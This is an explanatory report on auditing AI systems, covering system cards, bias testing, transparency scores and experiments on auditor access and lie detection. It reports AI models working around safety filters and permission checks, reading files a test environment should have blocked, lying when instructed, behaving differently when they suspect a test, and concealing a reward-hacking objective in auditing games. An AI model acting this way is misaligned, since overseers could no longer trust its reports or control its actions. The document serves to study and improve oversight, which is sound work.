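- an industry-funded body, like the British Safety Council;
- a non-profit organisation, like the Rainforest Alliance, which audits forestry;
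- an international organisation, like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The researchers do not choose between private firms and a government agency as auditors. Private firms have an incentive to innovate but also to keep their clients happy, while a government agency might be more independent but slower. The researchers' options for independent audits include an auditor whom the provider selects and pays, although that auditor would be a second party under the contract test.

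Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, extended the three layers to systems that generate images, audio and code. They again did not address who should conduct the audits or how to ensure that anyone acts on the results. Auditors in earlier surveys complained most about these problems, so the plan is more useful for organising audits than for holding companies accountable for the results.

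Some risks lie outside any technical audit. A model that translates well may put translators out of work even though it has no fault to fix. Malicious users also have an advantage, because they need only one weakness while the provider has to guard against every weakness.

### Which layers auditors carry out

Model testing is the most developed layer. Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside assessments of frontier developers as of December 2025 and found that most focused on models' capabilities and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception. But these assessments are rarely the full model audit described in the plan. Evaluators typically have a few weeks at most, and sometimes only days. They rarely if ever see the training data that the four researchers want model auditors to inspect. They could easily miss the memorised addresses in the recruitment example.

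Work on applications is also common, but much of it covers only part of what the plan requires. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe user studies, simulated tasks and compliance checks, but find that auditors mostly examine final outputs and may miss effects that arise between components. The plan calls for external auditors, but most of the whole-system audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed were internal. Continuous monitoring by outsiders is also rare. Brundage and colleagues describe current assessments of frontier systems as one-off snapshots, and companies frequently update those systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them.

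Outsiders rarely carry out full governance audits. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. The main exception is conventional information security, where some leading developers hire auditors to check their controls against established standards. Those checks may not cover risks specific to AI, such as theft of a model's weights. Outsiders have also done early reviews of how companies assess risk. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report.

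Governance audits are rare, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. For example, a company may offer a well-protected public chatbot but give one customer a riskier version, or it may relax a filter after passing a test. They also want auditors to examine computing hardware, partly because records of its use could reveal training runs or internal systems that the auditors do not know about.

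Their proposal also grades audits into four levels by how much confidence they can provide. An audit at the lowest level checks a particular system, typically over a few weeks, using some non-public information. An audit at the next level takes months and draws on staff interviews and extensive internal documents, which brings it closer to the governance audit in the three-part plan. They consider the lowest level the highest that current audits reach, and the top two not yet feasible.

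Pinacho-Davidson (2026) argues in *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* that firms buying access to a model cannot make its provider open its records, so they should concentrate on what they can inspect. They would first test the model from outside, then test the application with knowledge of its users, rules and setting. They would rate a harmful answer in ordinary conversation as more severe than one that takes deliberate manipulation to produce. The application would also generate a digitally signed record with every relevant answer, showing the sources and components used to produce it.

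This is a practical starting point for a customer with little bargaining power, although it is still a proposal. In the recruitment example, it could uncover the instruction about uninterrupted employment and might expose the leaked addresses. It would not reveal that a manager at the provider can secretly waive safety tests.

Chaturvedi and colleagues object that the three-part plan covers auditing but not the whole of accountability, and that it lacks links to enacted law, a treatment of cybersecurity and adjustments for different sectors. The objection about accountability is the most serious, since the four researchers deliberately left action after an audit outside their scope. They published the plan before the EU adopted its AI Act, which partly explains the missing links to law. They suggested using existing sector bodies, such as medical-device regulators, for application audits,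 but did not set out separate procedures for each sector.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends an internal audit team to give boards and regulators assurance about controls on catastrophic risks, alongside outside evaluations. Such a team would help strengthen governance checks, the weakest layer, but could not replace the external governance audit that the four researchers want.

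Companies have meanwhile published more of the policies that governance auditors would check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had issued or updated fuller safety frameworks. It also finds that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, clear decision-making authority and genuinely independent audits. Anthropic commits to third-party audits in its framework. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies agreed in December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

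## What companies report when they test their own models

Developers do most of the testing of their models themselves, although the three-part plan calls for outsiders to audit them. In July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic promised the White House that they would carry out these first-party audits before releasing new models. Developers publish the results in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Some older models came with a "technical report" or "model card" instead.

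Shieh and Monroe-White (2025), in *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, reviewed ten self-audits: five from Anthropic, two each from Google and Meta, and one from OpenAI. They wanted to know whether the tests would catch discrimination against people who use a chatbot for ordinary purposes, such as homework or job applications. The audits included 23 evaluations of social bias and discrimination, 14 of which used public benchmarks. In 17 of the 23, the testers assumed to some degree that the user was hostile or that the setting was already harmful, such as a conversation full of hate speech. Shieh and Monroe-White call this "seeing red", after red-teaming. Most people never try to make a chatbot say something offensive, but it may still treat them unfairly.

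### Six kinds of bias test

Shieh and Monroe-White sort the evaluations into six groups and give examples of harms that each kind of test would miss.

| Test | Companies | What testers do | A harm the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing hostile requests | All four | Ask for something harmful, such as jokes about a Muslim wheelchair user, and count refusals | A woman asks for a résumé and gets one with less work experience than a man's |
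| Reducing toxic language | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Give the model a leading sentence, such as one about which waiters give better service, and score how toxic the continuation is | A moderation tool removes a post in which someone describes a racist attack on a relative |
| Multiple-choice questions | Google, Meta, Anthropic | Say that Nancy and Donald stayed behind after a maths class, and ask who is bad at maths; the right answer is "unknown" | A student asks for a story about a star pupil, and the model has John help Maria, who has just moved from Mexico |
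| Writing about particular groups | Google, Meta | Ask what people commonly know about Muslims, and score the tone of the reply | In another story, Charlie helps "cantankerous" Ahmed from Cairo, who struggles with English |
| Translation | Google | Check whether the model translates "he" and "she" correctly | Software translating phone calls confuses the Arabic word for "payment" with part of a grenade launcher |
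| Hypothetical decisions | Anthropic | Describe an invented job applicant, change their race, age or gender, and ask for a yes or no | A family loses a public benefit because an agency relies on a biased system |

The clearest example of the problem is the multiple-choice test, which takes its questions from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Some questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer them, so the model passes by choosing "unknown". A model asked to write a story doesn't have that option, because it has to name the characters and decide which one is clever. It could answer every BBQ question correctly and still write the story about John and Maria.

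A single story like that proves little, since some pupils called Maria do struggle at school. The harm comes from repeating the pattern across many stories. Shieh and colleagues found in an earlier study that language models disproportionately gave names such as Juan to struggling students. A class that used a chatbot all year might notice the pattern, but software that scores one reply at a time cannot detect it.

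Companies often used another AI model, sometimes a competitor's, to score the replies or write the test material, and any bias in those tools carries over into the test. Anthropic used a dataset whose toxicity labels came partly from OpenAI's moderation tool, Meta used sentences written by OpenAI's GPT-3, and OpenAI used a benchmark that relied on Google's Perspective API. Meta also used VADER, a simple program that scores the tone of a text from its words but does not identify which character the unkind words describe.

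Human red-teamers sometimes had little guidance. In one exercise, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they "do not define what 'harmful' means" and let the testers decide for themselves. Shieh and Monroe-White object that red teams tend to be Western, white and college-educated, and might not recognise harms that other people would.

### How far the review still applies

The review covers older models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Claude 3, which their developers have since replaced. It examines only bias, so its figures do not describe how companies test for other dangers. The companies may also have run unpublished bias tests. Deciding whether a test "sees red" takes some judgement.

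The examples of missed harms vary in quality. The résumé and story examples come from experiments with language models. The translation error comes from military use, where the people at risk were not the software's users. The public benefits example comes from a 2018 book on older automated systems.

Bias can also run in different directions in different tasks. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated job applicants. The models rated women and racial minorities slightly higher than white men, often by a few percentage points. The gap persisted when the researchers changed the prompts or removed the interview transcripts. So a model might write a weaker résumé for a woman but rate her more highly as a candidate, and an auditor who tested only one of these tasks would misjudge the other.

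Recent company reports weaken one part of Shieh and Monroe-White's argument, that companies were overstating dangers such as bioweapons. They cited a 2024 study that found no added risk from the models of the time. Anthropic now judges that its Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It would be reckless not to test how such models respond to hostile users, but those tests will not find a biased résumé, so companies also need tests that will.

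### A system card from 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. They are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is more than 200 pages long and covers far more than the reports that Shieh and Monroe-White reviewed. About 50 pages deal with alignment, including whether the model deceives users or evades oversight. Other chapters cover hacking, how the model acts as an agent on a computer, and its possible welfare.

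Some of the newer tests concern ordinary or vulnerable users. Anthropic tested how its model handles conversations about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and how often it refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The company also tested conversations with several turns, which can reveal problems that a single question would not.

The section on bias and integrity takes up only seven pages. Its three headings, which Anthropic had already used in a June system card, are political even-handedness, election integrity and BBQ, the same multiple-choice benchmark that appears in the older reports. No section compares the letters, résumés or stories that the model writes about different people. On this evidence, Anthropic has greatly expanded its testing since 2023 but has not closed the gap that Shieh and Monroe-White identified. One company's cards cannot show whether other companies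 have.

Developers publish unflattering results about their own models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and more willing to say something it knows to be false when a company instructs it to and the harm seems low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests among the models compared in tests of agentic work. OpenAI acknowledges in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

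### Full access, and control of the questions

Developers can run tests that outsiders usually cannot. Anthropic, for example, tested versions of one of its models from different points in training, including a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Its staff also reviewed training data and examined the model's internal activity.

The company also monitored the model during internal use. In fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or launched other agents with the checks switched off. At that rate, an outsider who sampled 300 outputs would have at least a 97 percent chance of seeing no examples.

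A developer can also act on its findings sooner, because it can test a model during training, change it and test it again before anyone outside the company has used it. For example, Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its own website made the model better at handling harmful requests. An outsider who first sees the model on release day can only report problems that users may already have encountered.

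One objection to self-testing is that the developer decides which harms to look for, how to measure them, what score counts as a failure and which results to publish. These choices can skew the findings even when the developer is honest, since a company that worries mainly about hackers will write a lot of tests about hackers.

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns shows how much discretion companies have in interpreting their own results. The company measured how well the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could plan and run a covert propaganda operation. The score fell within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic designed the test, set the threshold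 and judged the result itself.

Political bias raises a similar problem. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the company trains Claude to be "even-handed", that is, to discuss opposing views with equal depth and engagement. The company tests for the same quality. Someone who thinks a chatbot should correct a false political claim more bluntly might reject that standard, however well Claude scores.

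Outside testers reduce this problem but do not remove it. Anthropic ran most of the September evaluations itself but also used external testers. The non-profit METR reached findings consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of speeding up AI research. Another partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to access. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated its severity as low. Readers have to trust that rating, although outsiders with internal access have begun to check some companies' risk reports.

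A developer cannot test every product that other firms will build on its model. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies that deploy models therefore need to test and disclose too. But a developer could test well-known uses, such as those involving résumés and homework, before release.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their models. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses.) Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe the latest edition, which covers 13 companies. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point:

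- 34 on what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and human labour;
- 30 on the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release;
- 36 on what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse.

One indicator is whether the company has published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for six others, using AI agents to help search for information and checking the agents' findings by hand. They also gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

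IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14. In the middle, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best, perhaps because business customers can demand information before signing a contract. Companies that publish their models' weights did not always score well. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all publish theirs, averaged only 30.

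| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The averages overstate the rise and probably the fall. In 2023 the researchers used only information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, made some harder to satisfy, and added four companies, all of which scored below average.

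There is good evidence that companies have become less transparent. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points. Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14, while IBM and Writer improved. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74 to 30 percent. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

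Most companies publish many evaluations, but Wan and colleagues found that they often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Suppose a model saw 30 of a test's 100 questions during training. If it answers all 30 correctly but only 60 percent of the other 70, it scores 72, and a reader who doesn't know about the overlap will think the model is better than it is.

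The index measures disclosure, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe. It also cannot verify whether a company's statements are true. New disclosure laws in California and the EU may raise some scores. But Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure, which the public cannot see.

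### What a reader needs to check a test

The transparency index covers a company's practices as a whole. Staufer and colleagues propose an *audit card* that would record the circumstances of a particular test along with its result. The card could be a separate document or a section of a system card. They based the design on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts.

An audit card has six parts: who the auditors were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the auditors would justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. They could redact confidential details.

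Current reports leave out many details about the testing. Of the 20 that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven specified the testers' access or resources, and three described how an organisation chose its testers, its contracts with them or their conflicts of interest. None stated what changes to the model would make the results out of date. Reporting varied even within one company, with average scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2.

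Official rules and company policies did not require much more. Among 21 governance frameworks, only eight required or recommended reporting on how auditors were chosen and paid, and only two on the auditors' access and resources. None of the six company policies in the sample covered access and resources.

An audit card would help readers recognise a weak test without making the test any stronger. In the researchers' scoring, a report with no outside review would get full marks for that item if it openly said so and justified it. Filling in the card also takes time, which could burden small organisations, and readers would still have no independent proof that the answers were true.

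Together, the audit card, the transparency index and the problems in companies' own reports suggest what a reader needs to know about a test:

- which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, and whether customers get the same one;
- the prompts, or a fair sample of them, and how the testers chose them;
- the settings, including any tools and how long the model could reason;
- who or what graded the replies, and how often a second grader agreed;
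- the number of trials, the margin of error and what result would have counted as a failure;
- how much the test overlaps with the training data;
- whether the model recognised the test, and how that changed its behaviour;
- who ran the test, who paid for it, and how much time and access they had;
- which version of the report is current, and what would make its findings out of date.

The choice of grader can change a result. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade its test of political even-handedness, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for a pair of replies when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Because Anthropic published the comparison, readers can see that part of Llama 4's score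 depends on how the grader interprets "even-handed".

Companies also revise their reports after publication. Two days after Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it corrected several charts that named the wrong model version. It also corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had performed best on one test, from "max effort" to "high effort". A changelog at the front of the report lists the corrections.

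The effect of a model's awareness of being tested is much harder to check. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) tried to work out what Anthropic had found about Claude Mythos 5.2. The company had used tools that read the model's internal activity during simulated situations. A grader found that in 43 percent of the transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

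Anthropic's disclosure was confusingly worded and incomplete, according to cheema. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, which would make the safety results too optimistic. It might also take a risk that it would avoid with a real user, because it thinks nothing is at stake. Readers of the system card cannot tell which happened more often, and only someone with access to the transcripts and the model's internals could find out.

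## How much access an auditor needs: three controlled experiments

Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too little for a rigorous audit and want outside auditors to see a model's internals as well as its replies. Companies resist this, citing trade secrets, privacy and the risk of having their models copied. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures what an auditor gains from deeper access and tests whether more queries or more computing capacity can replace it.

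### The case for looking inside

Black-box testing can prove that a model has a fault but not that it has none, because nobody can try every prompt. A company that knows the test can also train its model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can search for failures much more efficiently if they can see a model's internals. They can then calculate gradients, which show how small changes to a prompt would affect the reply, and let a program adjust the prompt step by step until the model fails. Researchers used this method on openly available models and found that the resulting attacks were among the most effective against GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose internals OpenAI and Anthropic kept private. So outsiders can sometimes get part of the benefit without the company's help.

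Auditors with deep access can also fine-tune a model (train it further) to find out whether it still has dangerous knowledge. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge often remains, and a small number of new training examples can make it accessible again.

Casper and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare replies to users who call themselves conservative or liberal, but can only report on the examples tried. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program can't do better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the information it would need to pander. If the program does beat chance, that is weaker evidence that the model panders, since it might represent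 a user's politics and still answer everyone the same way.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) criticizes black-box testing more bluntly, describing it as mostly asking a machine whether it is safe.

### Why companies limit access

Even ordinary API access carries risks for a company. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used it to work out characteristics of a model, extract training data and train rival models on its replies. Deeper access could expose trade secrets and personal information as well.

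In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe how the risks grow with access. An outsider may be able to infer a model's size and design from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards for a cyberattack. Someone who evaluates several companies' models could unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. Access also takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

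Evaluators' own security is also a concern. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* summarises a 2026 report by Louise Marie Hurel, Elijah Glantz and Daniel Cuthbert for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They found that evaluators' access varies enormously between companies and countries, and that there is no common framework for granting it.

Casper and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks. A company could let auditors test a model through a special API, so that the weights never leave its servers. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version first. For unrestricted access, they could work in a secure room on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts could bind them to secrecy, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how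 to competitors, since AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers. But they concede that nobody has yet designed an API that is both flexible enough for a rigorous audit and reliably secure.

Companies may also have self-interested reasons, since a thorough audit could reveal poor performance or careless risk management, damaging their reputation or exposing them to lawsuits. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers control who gets into their research access programmes and can favour less commercially threatening work. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

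Outside researchers have described most of these reasons. Their accounts show what could go wrong, but they are weaker evidence of what companies consider when they refuse a request.

### How the experiments work

Goyal and colleagues wanted to replace a general argument about access with measurements for particular tasks. Their experiments vary three resources together:

- **Access** is how much of the model the auditor can see.
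- **Data** is how many queries the auditor can make, or how many of the model's replies the auditor has.
- **Compute** is the size of the program that the auditor uses to analyse the results.

A *probe*, a small neural network, stands in for the auditor. It receives whatever the auditor would see and learns to give the audit's answer, such as "this reply is a lie". To train it, the researchers need many examples for which they already know the right answer. They then test it on examples not used in training.

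A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, until the last produces an output. The researchers give the auditor access to this process in steps. At first, the auditor sees only the output. The second step adds a score or probability, and each later step adds a hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output and moving back towards the input. At each step, the researchers keep what the probe has already learned and train a new section to read the extra information.

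The researchers trained a probe for every combination of the three resources, repeating each combination 64 times with different data or random starting points. They then drew level curves, which connect combinations that produce equally good audits. If a curve runs from little access and many queries to much access and few queries, the auditor can trade one for the other. If a curve runs parallel to the access axis, extra access doesn't improve the audit.

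The results for Mistral, one of the language models in the third experiment, show how this works. The researchers scored the probe by AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With the largest probe, all of these combinations scored about 0.90:

- 100 replies and five hidden layers;
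- 180 replies and two hidden layers;
- 300 replies and one hidden layer.

An auditor of Mistral could therefore make up for losing access to four hidden layers by collecting 200 more replies. Losing the last layer would be much harder to make up for, because with no hidden layers the score was only 0.88 even with 3,000 replies.

All three experiments share some limits. A better probe might score higher with the same resources, so the scores are a minimum for what an auditor could achieve. The level curves use the best of the 64 runs, so they somewhat overstate how well a typical run does. Real auditors also usually lack a large set of examples with known answers, since finding the answers is the purpose of the audit.

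The highest level of access in the experiments also falls well short of what Casper and colleagues want. Goyal and colleagues call it white-box access, but their probes only read a model's internal activity. This level did not include receiving the weights, calculating gradients, fine-tuning the model or looking at its training data. The experiments therefore test only one benefit of deeper access.

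### Measuring a fairness gap

In the first experiment, the auditor estimates a *demographic parity gap*, which is the difference between the rates at which a model makes a favourable decision for two groups:

gap = | approval rate for group A − approval rate for group B |

If a lender's model approves 60 percent of applicants in one group and 50 percent in the other, the gap is 10 percentage points. The measure does not adjust for differences between the groups that might justify the gap, such as income.

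The auditor has to estimate the two rates from a sample. Suppose the auditor submits 50 applications from each group and happens to see exactly 60 and 50 percent approved. The usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.19

The estimate is 10 points, give or take about 19. The true gap could be nearly 30 points or zero, or the second group could have the higher rate. With 2,000 applications per group, the margin shrinks to about 3 points, and the auditor can be fairly confident that the gap lies between 7 and 13. Halving the margin takes four times as many queries. Seeing the model's hidden layers would not change this calculation, because it depends only on the decisions.

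Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of two categories. Each input had five numbers: one for the group and four for other features. The researchers invented all the data. They trained some classifiers to reduce the gap and others to widen it, so that the probe's examples would cover a broad range of gaps. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 others. For each estimate, the probe received between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, along with the classifier's responses.

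Data and compute reduced the error more than access did. For all but the smaller probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, while more access cut it by only 1 to 3. With 100 queries and a large probe, estimates based on the decisions alone were quite accurate.

The result for access makes sense, because the gap is a property of the model's decisions, which are already visible. The result for compute may depend more on this probe's design. The probe compared every query with every other, so 100 queries produced 5,450 input numbers, which the smallest probes had to pass through one or two artificial neurons. An auditor who subtracts one approval rate from the other needs hardly any computing capacity.

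Charnock and colleagues note that limits on how fast outsiders can query a commercial model may prevent them from collecting enough results for a statistically meaningful test. A company could therefore block a fairness audit by allowing too few queries, even if it hid none of the model's internals.

### Catching a swapped answer

A simple fairness audit assumes that the company reports its model's actual decisions. In the second experiment, the company misreports them. For example, if an auditor submits a loan application that the model would reject, the company secretly runs a similar application that the model approves and reports that approval instead. Researchers call this *fairwashing* when a company does it to make a model look fairer than it is.

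The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers, again on invented data with five numbers per input. For every query they created one honest response and one swapped response. For each substitute, the model had to reach the opposite decision with similar confidence, and the substitute had to resemble the original as closely as possible. The probe then had to classify whether a response belonged to the query it had received.

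With only the yes-or-no decision, the probe's AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance. More queries and larger probes didn't help, because an auditor who doesn't already know how the model decides can't tell which answer is the real one. On average, the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it still carried traces of the application the company had really run.

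Access mattered most in this task. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and more compute rarely helped beyond the smallest probe sizes. Even with access to all the hidden layers, detection was far from perfect on average, although that average includes probes trained on a single query per model.

The auditor needs more access when the company cheats more carefully. In an earlier version, the researchers swapped in the most similar application with the opposite decision, without matching the model's confidence. Most of these substitutes were borderline cases, so their raw scores were suspiciously close to zero. The auditor could catch nearly all of them from the raw scores, without access to the hidden layers.

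In the experiment, the company swapped the application but handed over the real internal activity that the substitute produced. A more determined company might forge that activity too. Goyal and colleagues think forging many consistent layers would be harder than changing one answer, but they did not test this. They also did not test the most direct remedy, which is to give the auditor the model itself so that the auditor could run the application and check whether the answer matched.

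The classifiers in the first two experiments each had 865 adjustable numbers, while the smallest language model in the third experiment has 24 billion. The first two experiments show how the three resources can interact in simple cases, but their figures should not be applied to a large language model.

### Detecting lies by language models

Only the third experiment used language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, all with published weights. The numbers are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. The probe's task was to classify each reply from a model as a lie or not.

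The replies came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies by language models. In the main set, a user asks whether a statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model to answer honestly or to deceive. For example, when told to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek is a traditional Kyrgyz dish. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive, answered wrongly, and normally got that statement right, so honest mistakes did not count as lies.

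The data for each model included about 450 statements and just over 5,000 replies. The researchers trained and tested the probe on different statements, so it could not succeed by memorising facts. Its input included the user's question and the model's reply, but not the hidden instructions. The table shows the largest probe's scores, averaged across the four models.

| What the probe could see | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
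|---|---:|---:|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Reply text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Those and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| All of those and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The hidden layer nearest the output helped most, adding 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with that one layer and 100 replies did slightly better than an auditor with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers. More replies also helped, especially without hidden layers, but on average they could not fully replace those layers. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

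The results differed between the models in ways the averages hide. Given only the text of 3,000 replies, a small probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. Word probabilities and deeper layers also raised scores more for Mistral. A rule that set the right level of access for Gemma might give auditors of Mistral too little.

The high scores may also exaggerate how well the probe detects lying. The model had read the instruction to deceive before it replied, so the probe may have learned to detect traces of that instruction in the model's internal activity rather than the lie itself. Those traces would be absent in a model that deceives a user without being instructed to.

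To investigate, the researchers tried the same probes on three kinds of lie that they had not trained them on:

- **Denying knowledge.** A user with a harmful purpose asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model falsely claims that it doesn't.
- **Choosing a wrong answer.** A user with a harmful purpose asks a multiple-choice question, and the model picks an answer that it would not normally give.
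- **Misdescribing itself.** The model claims, for example, to be selfish when it normally describes itself as supportive.

The average score with full access and 3,000 replies fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Liars' Bench does not include every kind of lie for every model, so the comparison is incomplete.

| Kind of lie | Model | Reply text | All levels of access |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Denying knowledge | Llama | 0.54 | 0.56 |
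| | Mistral | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| | Qwen | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Choosing a wrong answer | Llama | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| | Mistral | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| | Qwen | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Misdescribing itself | Llama | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| | Gemma | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Full access beat the reply text alone in every row, but more access did not always help. When models chose a wrong answer, word probabilities without hidden layers scored 0.57 for Llama and 0.56 for Mistral. Adding the hidden layers brought both scores back down to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The probe had probably overfit to one kind of lie, which made it worse at detecting another.

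With hidden layers, going from 100 replies to 3,000 also lowered the average score on new kinds of lie, although it raised the score on the original kind. Larger probes helped a little in both cases. An auditor who trained a lie detector on one kind of deception could collect more data and see its score rise to 0.99, even as the detector got worse at catching the deception that matters to the audit.

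Among the new lies, the probes scored best on those in which models misdescribed themselves. In that set, models could again have hidden instructions to lie. This fits the suspicion that the probes partly detected instructions, but doesn't prove it, because the three kinds of lie also differ in other ways, including the length of the replies.

### Searching for a hidden objective

To use a probe, someone must first choose what to test for. But in many audits, the auditor doesn't know what is wrong with the model, or whether anything is. Researchers have studied this problem with *auditing games*, in which one group gives a model a secret flaw and others try to find it.

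In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not.

The game supports the case for deeper access, but one team's failure is weak evidence. It also can't show which kind of access made the difference, because the winning team that Goyal and colleagues describe had both weights and training data. In another game that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

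Games with human players are hard to repeat because players who know the answer can't play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent. They created 56 versions of Llama 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses.

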